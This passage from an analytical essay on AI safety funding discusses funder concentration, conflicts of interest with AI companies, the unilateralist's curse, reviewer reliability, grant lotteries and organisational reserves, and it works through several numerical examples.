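New donors can make funding less dependent on one person while giving one organisation more control over grants. Coefficient now offers free advice to other major donors, according to The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* names Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation as the two main vehicles for the coming AI wealth. If new donors gave another $500 million through Coefficient, Moskovitz's share of the money would fall from 56 to 44 per cent. But Coefficient's share of the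 grantmaking would rise from 54 to 64 per cent, and an applicant its staff had turned down would be no better off.

### Concentration by subject

A dominant funder's choice of subjects can also shape a field. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) sorted that year's technical safety grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). Of the $28 million in grants it found, 68 per cent went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. Technical grants for other work were on track to total $10.8 million that year, down from $62.1 million in 2022. The author classified most grants by name alone and expected some errors.

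The full-year share was probably lower. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* puts spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million, and Coefficient later gave its 2024 total for technical research as $46 million. If both figures use the same definitions, benchmarks made up a little over half of the total.

Open Philanthropy had a good reason to emphasise evaluations. It argued that governments and regulators needed reliable measurements of dangerous capabilities, and that existing tests were inadequate. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* links most of the evaluation grants to a single call for proposals. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were soon using some of the new benchmarks. But when one funder supplies most of a field's money, its decision to focus on one topic, even if sensible, can leave researchers on other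 topics with nobody to ask for funding.

But Coefficient's spending on technical research more than tripled in 2025, and that year's call for proposals covered 21 research areas. In its guide, Open Philanthropy (2025) marks its favourite areas with a star and those where it will set a high bar with a dagger, and encourages applicants who are considering several to avoid the daggers. This advice is useful to applicants, but it also shows how a large funder can steer research without rejecting anyone, because a scientist with two ideas will naturally develop the one in a starred area.

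SFF's funding is concentrated in a different way, on a single cause. According to one breakdown of its 2025 recommendations, an estimated $29.4 million of $34.2 million, or 86 per cent, went to AI. The breakdown relied on recipients' websites, and because some organisations do several kinds of work, the true share could be between 82 and 89 per cent. Biosecurity received about 7 per cent. This concentration helps AI safety groups by giving them a second large source of money, but groups that work on nuclear war or general resilience to disasters have lost a backer that used to spread its grants more widely. In 2026 SFF added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, but expected them to distribute only $2 million to $4 million each.

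### The case for several large grantmakers

The adviser who doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year also argues that two grantmakers the size of Coefficient would be better than one twice as large. He admits a conflict of interest, because he runs an advisory firm for major donors and a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year, and either could gain if donors spread their money across more grantmakers. Much of his argument also concerns global health, where he worries about Coefficient and the charity evaluator GiveWell.

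He is mainly concerned that a grantee's survival can depend on one programme officer's decision, made with limited information. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. Having many other funders does little to reduce this risk if none of them could replace Coefficient's funding. Only two of the 12 other funders in Manifund's table expect to give as much in all of 2026 as Coefficient has promised to Resolution alone.

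He also thinks that people in separate organisations catch one another's mistakes better than colleagues in the same office do. Coefficient Giving acknowledged the danger in its 2025 letter, writing that it wanted to grow without becoming too bureaucratic to change course or losing its willingness to bet on neglected, and sometimes weird, topics. But even when managers encourage unusual bets, they still decide which ones look promising.

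Relying on one grantmaker also means relying on its reputation and its assets. The adviser points out that FTX's collapse did damage even though FTX supplied a fairly small part of the money. A large donor can also change plans, as Warren Buffett did. In 2006 he promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation instead of building his own, and many people praised the decision for avoiding duplicate overheads. He later dropped the foundation from the plans for his estate, and in 2026 he left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time. If he had built a second foundation of similar size, grantees would have had two places to apply all along.

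The adviser says that one organisation cannot assess a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant equally well, because they need different timetables and amounts of checking. This complaint applies less to AI safety, because Coefficient has already handed its career grants to BlueDot, and SFF's Speculators and Manifund's regrantors also make small grants quickly. The field has a greater shortage of funders that can give $10 million or more.

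Finally, he argues that a dominant funder influences what everyone else studies, because smaller funders tend to follow its assessments. The starred research areas make that easy to believe, but they don't show how many smaller funders copied them.

### Duplicated work and scarce staff

Donors who pool their money save a lot of effort. Anna McKelvey, who gives through a family fund, joined a project to reduce lead poisoning that Open Philanthropy had championed. She said in an Associated Press report carried by The Independent that donors who give together don't have to compete for talent or "do double work".

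Having a second organisation review a grant costs proportionally more when the grant is small. If a grantmaker's time costs $125 an hour and a proper review takes 50 hours, a second review costs $6,250, which is 0.6 per cent of a $1 million grant but 31 per cent of a $20,000 one. A second review is therefore easy to justify for large grants, but usually can't be justified for small ones.

Staff are harder to duplicate than reviews. Coefficient already has trouble hiring grantmakers, and a new foundation might poach the ones it has, which would add no experience to the field. If the foundation hired people with the same training and friends, it would probably repeat Coefficient's mistakes. The adviser suggests recruiting more widely, for example from the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Many of them know how to run a grants programme, but few could judge an interpretability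 proposal, so a new AI safety funder would still need scarce specialists.

Two organisations with different names may not be independent of each other. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* argues that the gift does nothing to spread power, because Coefficient is one of GiveWell's largest sources of money. The same objection applies to a new AI safety fund that gets most of its budget from Coefficient.

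### The unilateralist's curse

Having more funders also makes it more likely that someone will pay for a harmful project, since only one funder has to be optimistic about it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, but for decades no one established a wild population. Then in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

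In their model, everyone wants to do good, and each person makes an honest estimate of a project's value. The estimate is the true value, $V^*$, plus a random error. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that one person wrongly judges a harmful project to be worthwhile is $p = 1 - F(-V^*)$. The probability that at least one of $N$ people does so is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^N$$

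Suppose the errors follow a bell curve, and the project is harmful by exactly one standard deviation of the error ($V^* = -1$). One funder approves it with probability $p = 0.159$. With five funders, any of whom can pay for the whole project, the probability is

$$P = 1-(1-0.159)^5 \approx 0.58$$

A lone funder, by contrast, turns down more good projects. The table compares the harmful project with one that is as good as the first is harmful ($V^* = +1$).

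| Who decides | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 16% | 84% |
| Two funders, either of whom can pay | 29% | 97% |
| Five funders, any of whom can pay | 58% | More than 99.9% |
| Five funders who follow a majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Five funders, each with a veto | Less than 0.1% | 42% |

If good and harmful proposals are equally common, adding a second funder makes no difference on balance, because it raises the approval rate for each by 13 percentage points. Going from one funder to five helps only if more than about 73 per cent of proposals are good. But a majority vote among five funders approves more good proposals and fewer harmful ones than a single funder does, which is a strong argument against using the unilateralist's curse to justify keeping one dominant grantmaker. The adviser makes a similar point, that a lone funder has no peer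 who could talk it out of a mistake.

The calculation assumes that the funders' errors are independent. If all five hire from the same circle and read the same references, they will often make the same mistake, so a vote will protect them less. Each funder will also add less to the risk that one of them mistakenly acts alone.

Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways to avoid the unilateralist's curse. Funders can share their information and reasoning, which takes time and sometimes spreads dangerous information. They can defer to a group decision, such as a vote. Or each can raise its own threshold for funding a project to allow for the others. If projects range from good to bad with an average value of zero, and the errors in funders' estimates vary as much as the projects' true values, the best threshold rises from zero for one funder to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. When four funders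 use a threshold of 1 instead of zero, the chance that the harmful project goes ahead falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while the good one still has a 94 per cent chance. Funders can raise their thresholds without talking to each other, but they need a rough idea of how many others could pay for the project.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the objection that many advances came from people who ignored their peers, and that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. They reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than harmful ones, and that acting independently could have been useful in the past because most people deferred too much.

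Most AI safety projects that fail do no harm beyond wasting their budget. Requiring a majority of funders to approve projects that risk only money would save little and would prevent early grants to work such as Robert Miles's videos. Funders should decide jointly on proposals that could do serious harm, and leave each other free to fund the rest.

### Dependence on AI share prices

A group can have several funders and still lose them all at once. Suppose three funders each provide a third of its income, and each has a 10 per cent chance of stopping its grants next year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.1 per cent. If all three would stop when AI shares crashed, and for no other reason, the chance is 10 per cent. The group's Herfindahl index is 0.33 in both cases, because it measures only how income is divided among funders.

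New money will make this worse, because much of it will come from AI shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy* valued Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund at $75 billion to $100 billion before the company's flotation, depending on the price investors would accept. The $25 billion difference is more than 13 times what the 13 main funders expect to give in 2026. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that sceptics are unsure how much will be available to give because the sector is volatile.

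The OpenAI Foundation is an extreme case because nearly all its wealth is in one company. It ended 2024 with only about $14 million in assets, according to Investor.bg's *OpenAI е дарила 7,5 млн. долара преди преструктурирането си през 2024 г*. The 2025 restructuring left it with a 26 per cent stake in OpenAI, then worth about $130 billion. But this concentration need not make its AI safety grants unstable. If the stake fell by 80 per cent from its May 2026 value of $220 billion, the remaining $44 billion could fund grants of $250 million a year for 176 years, provided the Foundation could sell the shares. Its board's priorities therefore matter far more to grantees than OpenAI's share price does. By contrast, if someone at Anthropic plans to give away a fixed number of shares, an 80 per cent fall in their value would cut the gift by 80 per cent.

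### Conflicts of interest

AI wealth can also compromise the people who are supposed to check AI companies. Anthropic's safety policy calls for independent reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, wrote that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing, as Transformer reported. Even if it owns no Anthropic shares, a reviewer that gets a fifth of its budget from those employees could lose money by publishing a damning review, because the review could lower the share price and with it the value of next year's donations. Many employees may want strict reviewers, but the public cannot see their motives.

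Karnofsky's career shows how closely the field's funders and companies are linked. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient's main donors also have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz invested in its $124 million funding round in 2021. Forbes India valued his stake at about $500 million in November 2025, by which time he and Cari Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI, but their foundation gave its nonprofit $30 million in 2017.

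The nonprofit vehicle stops the couple from profiting personally. They still have a reason to want Anthropic to do well, though a weaker one, because any large return will go into their philanthropy.

Coefficient's newer policy of donating its shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) goes further. If Coefficient invests $10 million in a company whose value then rises tenfold, AMF can buy $100 million worth of mosquito nets, and Coefficient's AI programme gets nothing. Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be a large sum for AMF, which has raised $1.14 billion in its history.

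The separation is incomplete if Coefficient reacts to AMF's gains. Coefficient has supported the charity for 15 years, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). If the shares raised $100 million and Coefficient cut its own malaria grants by the same amount, the gain would end up in Coefficient's budget. Coefficient could prevent this by promising to set its grants to AMF regardless of the value of the shares. The policy also applies only "by default", so Coefficient should publish any exceptions.

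The Astralis Foundation is stricter. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, and from governments and political parties active in AI policy. A group that criticises AI companies can accept a grant from Astralis without worrying that the foundation's donors work for those companies. But this policy may become expensive. The shares that Anthropic's employees have pledged, together with the company's match, are worth about $66 billion at the offer price. One thousandth of that is $66 million, about two thirds of what Astralis plans to give in 2026.

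### Critics of the funders' influence

Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) points out that founders and investors who are accelerating AI are also spending billions to shape its effects on society. Sam Altman, for example, gave $14 million to a $60 million study of unconditional cash payments, an idea he had promoted as a response to lost jobs. The study found that the money gave people more freedom in choosing work and housing, but did not solve deeper problems such as chronic illness. Altman has since become less enthusiastic about a basic income. The researchers published mixed results on an idea their funder had promoted, but he had much less at stake than he would in a study of whether OpenAI should slow down.

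Campaigners who want to stop AI development accuse safety funders of protecting the AI companies. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, says Coefficient does not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Others expect Anthropic's new wealth to pay for technical researchers who work alongside the companies, while groups that want a halt lose out on funding. Coefficient's ties to Anthropic make the suspicion understandable, but a rejection is weak evidence of that motive, because a grantmaker with no connection to Anthropic might also turn down PauseAI US if it thought a pause was unrealistic or the campaign was likely to backfire.

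Conservatives have attacked Coefficient for different reasons. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* (2026) listed its old grants for criminal justice reform, including $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice. It quoted a critic who said the grantees' aims "make society less safe". Coefficient's spokesperson replied that the grants supported projects to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together, and that Coefficient stopped making them in 2021. A think tank that lobbies Republican legislators on AI safety may have to answer for those grants if Coefficient is its main funder, even though they have nothing to do with AI.

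Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Semafor that creating guardrails for AI is "a really natural role for philanthropy" because government won't move as fast. He also said that companies shouldn't necessarily regulate themselves. Tuna makes a related argument from nuclear power, where she thinks better early regulation could have prevented the accidents that turned the public against it. These are good reasons for someone to fund AI policy work, but they don't show how much of it one couple should fund, which is what worries many critics.

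Other funders with different views partly address that concern. Jaan Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, and SFF's 2025 recommendations included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a critic of the AI companies. An organisation that Coefficient rejects for wanting to restrict AI too much therefore has at least one large alternative. SFF may still exclude the most confrontational campaigns, because it refuses to support inflammatory messages.

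### What donors can do

A wealthy donor can help most by building up another grantmaking organisation. If the other 12 funders in the table had planned to give $148 million more between them in 2026, Coefficient's share would have fallen to half. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker on its staff to handle $30 million a year, so giving away the extra money would take about five people, or more at a foundation without Coefficient's experience. Their early choices would probably be worse than Coefficient's, and the donor would have to accept that to get a second opinion in later years.

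Coefficient Giving is trying something similar in global health. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers new funds $200,000 to $10 million to get started, and $10 million to $50 million or more to expand. Coefficient expects to support at least 13 funds, and will favour those that could attract more than $100 million from other donors. A programme like this for AI safety would be a cheap way to create alternative funders. The new funds would depend on Coefficient at first, so it should agree in advance to stay out of their grant decisions and to reduce its share on a fixed schedule. BlueDot is partly independent of Coefficient. It has raised $71 million, according to its chief executive, and at least 36 per cent of that came from Coefficient.

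Smaller donors can support groups that limit how much they accept from Coefficient, since each outside dollar may allow the group to accept another from Coefficient. They can also spread their giving over two or three grantmakers. A donor who gives $100,000 a year loses little by splitting it between a regrantor and the Transformative AI Fund, beyond an extra hour or two of reading.

Donors who hold shares in AI companies can protect grantees from a crash by selling some of those shares when they make a pledge. Someone who pledges $10 million over five years could put the full $10 million into cash and bonds on the first day. A crash would then no longer threaten the grant, but the donor would miss about $10 million in gains if the shares doubled.

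Funders need a place to discuss potentially harmful projects before anyone funds them. Lightcone Commons already brings several funders together, and it could ask them to vote on the few proposals that any evaluator considers dangerous. That would delay those grants, and an evaluator with a grudge could label a harmless project dangerous. Requiring evaluators to explain their objections in writing would make such abuse harder.

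### What grantees can do

A grantee can refuse to take more than half of its budget from one funder, but this rule can be very expensive. Suppose Coefficient offers a research group $3 million a year, and other funders offer $500,000. With a 50 per cent limit, the group can accept only $500,000 from Coefficient, so its budget falls from $3.5 million to $1 million. It would take a 71 per cent cut now to avoid the risk of an 86 per cent cut later. A gradual target makes more sense. To bring Coefficient's share down to 70 per cent without refusing any of its money, the group would have to raise a total of about $1.3 million from other funders.

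Strict limits are best for organisations whose influence depends on looking independent, such as those that test models for governments or advise both political parties. A group that works on the mathematics of alignment has less to gain from such limits, because readers can check a proof without trusting whoever paid for it.

| Step | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money from several kinds of funder | One rejection is less likely to be fatal | Time spent on applications and reports |
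| Refuse money from AI companies and their staff | More credible reviews of those companies | Loss of what may become the largest source of new money |
| Get a written right to publish unwelcome findings | Funders cannot suppress results | Some may decline to give |
| Name every large funder in public | Readers can judge possible bias | Critics get material, and private donors may leave |

In its article on Anthropic's wealth, Transformer, a news publication that covers AI, discloses that Coefficient is its primary funder and that Longview and Jeff Kaufman, who also appear in the article, have given money to its publisher. This disclosure takes one sentence and lets readers allow for the conflict of interest, though it doesn't remove it.

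Several funders outside Manifund's main table can help organisations diversify their funding. Halcyon Futures offers up to $3 million to start a nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, but it doesn't accept unsolicited requests. AI Forge, a programme of two American government agencies, gives university teams about $1.5 million each for a year of research on topics such as interpretability and control, and its budget comes from Congress rather than from technology shares.

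Every extra funder brings its own forms and deadlines. If applications, calls and reports take 40 hours a year for each grant, a group with ten grants of $50,000 spends 400 hours to raise $500,000, while a group with two grants of $250,000 spends 80. But the two-grant group loses half its income if one funder leaves, while the ten-grant group loses a tenth. For a team of three or four people, three to five funders of different kinds is probably a reasonable compromise, as long as they don't all get their money from the same person or company's shares.

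## Dealing with uneven results and unstable income

Having several funders protects a research group if one withdraws, but its income can still swing from year to year. The results of grants and the ratings evaluators give the same application vary just as widely. These three kinds of variation are easy to confuse. A funder whose last 20 grants achieved nothing may have chosen badly or been unlucky. A researcher whose application fails this year may have a weaker project than last year, harsher reviewers, or a funder with less money. A remedy for one can also worsen another, because a funder that moves money quickly to its most successful grantees makes income less stable for the others.

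### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long expected most of the good it does to come from a few grants. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that it would support work more than 90 per cent likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. On this view, a $1 million grant with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is as good as one certain to prevent 500.

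Karnofsky's case rests partly on past grants so successful that one could make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick was reportedly the only funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. He also compares philanthropy to venture capital, where a few companies earn most of the profit. He concludes that a funder should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement before making a grant, because the best opportunities are often ones that others have missed.

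Statisticians call results heavy-tailed when a few cases account for most of the total. A common model is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of each grant's value follows a bell curve. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}, \qquad \text{share of the top fraction } p = \Phi(\sigma - z_p)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and $z_p$ is the point on it that a fraction $p$ of grants exceed (1.28 for the top tenth). With $\sigma = 2$, the mean is $e^2$, or 7.4 times the median. The top tenth of grants produce $\Phi(2-1.28)$, or about 76 per cent of the value, and the top hundredth produce 37 per cent. The bottom half produce about 2 per cent. Roughly five grants in six do worse than the average, so a typical grant will look disappointing even in an excellent portfolio.

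Making many grants evens out results less than one might expect. The standard deviation of a single grant's value, as a multiple of the mean, is $\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2}-1}$, which is 7.3 here. For the average of 100 grants it is a tenth of that, or 73 per cent of the mean. Reducing it to 10 per cent would take about 5,400 grants, more than most AI safety funders will ever make. If one grantmaker's choices are really 50 per cent better than another's and each makes 100 grants, the better grantmaker will get better results only about 70 per cent of the time, so a donor who picks a grantmaker by its past successes is choosing partly on luck.

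### Whether AI safety grants fit the pattern

Nobody seems to have measured how the results of AI safety grants are distributed. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count Open Philanthropy's successes and offered $1,500 to get it done. But counting successes requires an agreed definition of success, and AI safety funders have no accepted unit for results.

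The available evidence is indirect. The logarithms of the Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness estimates for seven programmes have a standard deviation of about 2.9, an even wider spread than in the example. But errors in the estimates also widen the spread, and nobody can tell by how much. Seven programmes is also a very small sample.

MATS and Timaeus both grew enormously from small first grants, which gives some support to the same conclusion. But people remember these cases because they turned out well, and an organisation's growth does not show that it reduced any risk.

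The assumption is most plausible for new organisations and new research methods, since any number of people can copy a good method. It is less plausible for a grant that pays one more researcher at an established group. Training programmes fall in between, because each programme's result is an average over its participants, but a single graduate may found an important organisation.

The log-normal model also leaves out harm, because its values never fall below zero. A 90 per cent chance of failure is tolerable when the funder would lose only the money. Karnofsky himself advises funders to consider how much damage a misguided project could do.

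### How far reviewers agree

If a few projects matter far more than the rest, a funder will want to recognise them in advance. The best evidence on whether reviewers can do this comes from science funding. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It had 43 reviewers rate and criticise the same 25 applications, and found no agreement about which were better. The reviewers also disagreed on how many points a given number of strengths or weaknesses should add or take away.

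Researchers usually measure agreement by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. If all the variation comes from the applications, reliability is 1, and if none does, it is 0. Averaging more reviewers raises it. If one reviewer's reliability is $R_1$, the reliability of the average of $n$ reviewers is

$$R_n = \frac{nR_1}{1+(n-1)R_1}$$

A larger experiment found a little agreement between reviewers. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used ratings from 412 scientists, who each rated three of 48 NIH applications. The average of three reviewers' ratings had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken 12 reviewers.

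Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that such studies can make reviewers look worse than they are. NIH had funded all 25 applications in Pier's study, some after revision. Reviewers who can easily tell a good application from a bad one may still be unable to rank 25 good ones. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and her co-authors found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. Reliability fell to zero when they restricted the sample to less than about the top-rated 70 per cent. The same problem probably lowers Forscher's figure, because NIH eventually funded those 48 projects too, although half of the applications were early versions it had turned down.

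The largest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed about 89,000 of them.

| Study | Applications | Reliability of one reviewer | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25, all eventually funded | 0 (at most about 0.14) | 0 |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48, all eventually funded | About 0.08, from the formula | 0.2 with three reviewers |
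| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076, of every quality | 0.34 | 0.61 with three reviewers |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690, at four funders | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 with three to five reviewers |

Better reviewers would not solve the problem. Training them to score alike would achieve little, because only 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement in the Norwegian data came from stable habits such as harshness. Subject experts disagreed with one another about 15 per cent more than other reviewers, while reviewers required to study an application in depth disagreed about 6 per cent less. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more reviewers to help more, but reaching a reliability of 0.75, which is commonly considered good, would take 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

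Discussion can create a false impression of agreement. In an earlier analysis of the mock NIH reviews, agreement within each panel rose from 0.08 to 0.67 after the members talked, but agreement between panels stayed near zero because the panels had settled on different answers.

Some funders report much better agreement between reviewers. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that in a large European Union research programme, the experts reviewing the same application, usually three, gave it very similar scores. But similar scores do not prove that reviewers can tell applications apart. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had both the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores and the lowest reliability, because most of its applications received similar scores.

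### Agreement in AI safety rounds

No AI safety funder appears to have published a measure of how well its evaluators agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes how much money its recommenders directed to each organisation, but the recommenders do not all study the same applications. The three reviewers in the grantmaking.ai round could see one another's scores, so their agreement would be hard to interpret.

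A funder could find this out cheaply by having six evaluators assess the same 30 applications independently, spending five hours on each. This would take 900 hours and, at $125 an hour, cost $112,500, less than 0.2 per cent of what SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. The 30 applications should include weak ones, or the result would repeat the problem that Erosheva and colleagues found.

Until someone does this, the Norwegian figures are a reasonable guess. If two panels each fund a tenth of the same applications, and their average scores have a reliability of 0.5, only about a third of the first panel's choices would also be the second panel's. At a reliability of 0.2, the overlap would be 17 per cent, not much better than the 10 per cent expected by chance. A researcher turned down by one AI safety funder should therefore try another. Funders should also treat another grantmaker's rejection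 as weak evidence against a project, unless they know the reason for it.

### The case for drawing lots

If reviewers cannot rank the best applications, a funder could choose among them at random. In the usual partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak applications and the funder draws lots among the rest. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major funder to do this, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*.

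There is evidence that reviewers disagree most about the best applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measured how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application scored well enough to deserve funding. They agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the best. This is partly because two reviewers can disagree about how bad an application is and still both reject it.

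Funders that use lotteries give fairness as their main reason, according to *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* A draw takes no account of an applicant's race, gender or university. It can also end a deadlock, and it gives unusual projects a chance of funding that a cautious panel might not.

Lotteries can save work too. A large German funder draws lots and sends only the winning applications to reviewers. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* estimates that this costs 68 per cent less than ordinary review. Funded projects led by women rose by 23 per cent compared with the earlier procedure, although applications from women also rose by 10 per cent. About half of the applicants preferred the lottery. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes over the same period could explain some of these differences.

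The main argument against lotteries is that they may throw away useful information. Suppose project values follow the log-normal distribution above, a funder can support a tenth of the applicants, and a very large group of reviewers would rank all the projects correctly. The table shows the average value of the funded projects as a multiple of the average under a completely random draw.

| Reliability of the actual panel | Fund the top tenth | Draw lots among the top fifth |
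|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 0.6 | 6.1 | 3.8 |

Even a panel with a reliability of 0.2 does more than three times as well as choosing at random. Because a few projects are worth far more than the rest, small differences in rank matter, and a lottery among the top fifth yields between a quarter and more than a third less value than following the ranking.

The calculation depends on reviewers' shared judgement being right, and their record in science is discouraging. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reports that the scores did little to predict how much the funded projects produced. Suppose the correlation between the ideal group's ranking and the logarithm of a project's value is only 0.3, and the panel's reliability is 0.5. Funding the top tenth then does 2.0 times as well as chance, and the lottery does 1.7 times as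 well. This loss is small enough that saving reviewers' time could make up for it.

For AI safety, a lottery would suit small, similar grants, such as career grants just above and below the funding bar. It would be a bad way to choose among projects that could do serious harm, because someone needs to examine each plan. The public may also dislike lotteries. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* warns that giving less weight to peer review could damage trust in funders and frustrate researchers who want merit to decide.

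A lottery would also let funders run a randomised test of their grants, as a training programme can by awarding places at random. In the grantmaking.ai round, for example, the organisers could have drawn lots among the 91 endorsed applications, then checked a year later whether the winners were more likely than the others to still be working on AI safety. By combining results from several rounds, funders could detect a difference too small to show up in one.

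### How funding disappears

Even a well-regarded project can lose its income. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, some grantees had to return money, and others had counted on grants that the FTX Future Fund promised but never paid, according to Transformer. American bankruptcy law lets administrators reclaim some gifts that a company made up to two years before it failed.

Having to return a grant is worse than losing a promised one. A hypothetical charity that received $300,000 in August, spent $100,000 of it by November and expected another $300,000 in January would plan on having $500,000. If administrators reclaim the whole first grant and the second payment never comes, the charity will instead be $100,000 in debt. A reserve meant to cover only the missed payment would be too small.

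The field now has more money available for emergencies. SFF's Speculators, who approve quick grants, have a combined budget of about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which started in 2023, specialises in urgent gaps and has made more than 150 grants. But Coefficient expects to give $1 billion in 2026, and the Speculators' budget would cover about a week of that.

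A fund's grants can also fall sharply while it still has money. The Long-Term Future Fund gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, in 100 to 200 grants a year. For 2025, Manifund found only $1.2 million in the fund's public database, in 20 grants. The true figure may be higher because the fund records grants late. Its recorded total for 2026 rose from $0.3 million to $0.69 million within two weeks, after it entered seven earlier grants. But giving still fell in 2025 unless the true total was more than four times the recorded one.

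When the fund closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, three times its recorded giving for 2025. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, by one of its managers, gives other reasons for closing besides the legal difficulties of unusual grants: the managers had other work they found more useful, and several new grantmakers had entered the field. These reasons are sensible, but they didn't help people who needed a small grant in 2025. Philanthropic spending on AI safety was growing fast that year, but BlueDot Impact, which now makes most of the field's small grants, had barely begun making them.

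The closure also left donors with less information. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that its favourable evaluation of the old fund does not carry over to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team and a different scope. The closing announcement similarly attributes the old fund's record mostly to particular people's judgement.

### How long reserves last

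An organisation's runway is the number of months it can operate on the money it holds. A research group that spends $1 million a year might get $800,000 of it from one funder. If that funder has a 20 per cent chance of withdrawing each year, the chance that it withdraws within five years is $1-0.8^5$, or 67 per cent.

With six months of runway, the group has $500,000 in reserve. If the main funder leaves, other funders still give $200,000 a year, so the group spends about $67,000 a month more than it receives, and the reserve lasts seven and a half months. With 18 months of runway, the reserve is $1.5 million and lasts 22 and a half months.

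Whether a group survives losing its funder depends on how quickly it can find a replacement. Suppose the search takes a year on average, with the same chance of success every month. The group could also halve its spending as soon as the funder leaves.

| | 6 months of runway | 18 months of runway |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve lasts, with no cuts | 7.5 months | 22.5 months |
| Chance of closing because of a withdrawal in the next five years | 43% | 14% |
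| Reserve lasts, with spending halved | 20 months | 60 months |
| Chance of closing because of a withdrawal in the next five years | 18% | Less than 1% |

Halving its spending immediately protects the group with the small reserve almost as well as tripling the reserve would. But it also means dismissing people, and a group that loses half its researchers may never get them back. Most directors would probably wait a few months before making the cuts, so the chance of closing is between the two figures.

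A full round at SFF takes six to eight months, so a group with six months of runway would avoid cuts only if it applied almost immediately and succeeded at the first attempt. Twelve months is a more sensible minimum for a group with one dominant funder.

Large reserves reduce what the field can spend on research now. An extra year of runway for this group ties up $1 million, and if every recipient of the $1.85 billion expected in 2026 held 18 months of funding at that rate, nearly $2.8 billion would be unspent.

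Sharing a reserve is cheaper if funders withdraw independently. Suppose ten such groups each want another $1 million in case their main funder leaves. Separate reserves would total $10 million. A shared fund of $4 million could cover four groups, and the chance that more than four lose their main funder in any one year is only about 3 per cent. But the shared fund could run out if all ten groups depended on the same donor or on AI shares.

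### Small first grants and larger renewals

Heavy-tailed results are a reason to try many projects and then put more money into the best. Suppose a funder has $10 million and 100 promising projects whose value per dollar follows a log-normal distribution. It could give each $100,000, or it could give each $50,000, wait a year, and divide the remaining $5 million among the ten that seem to have done best.

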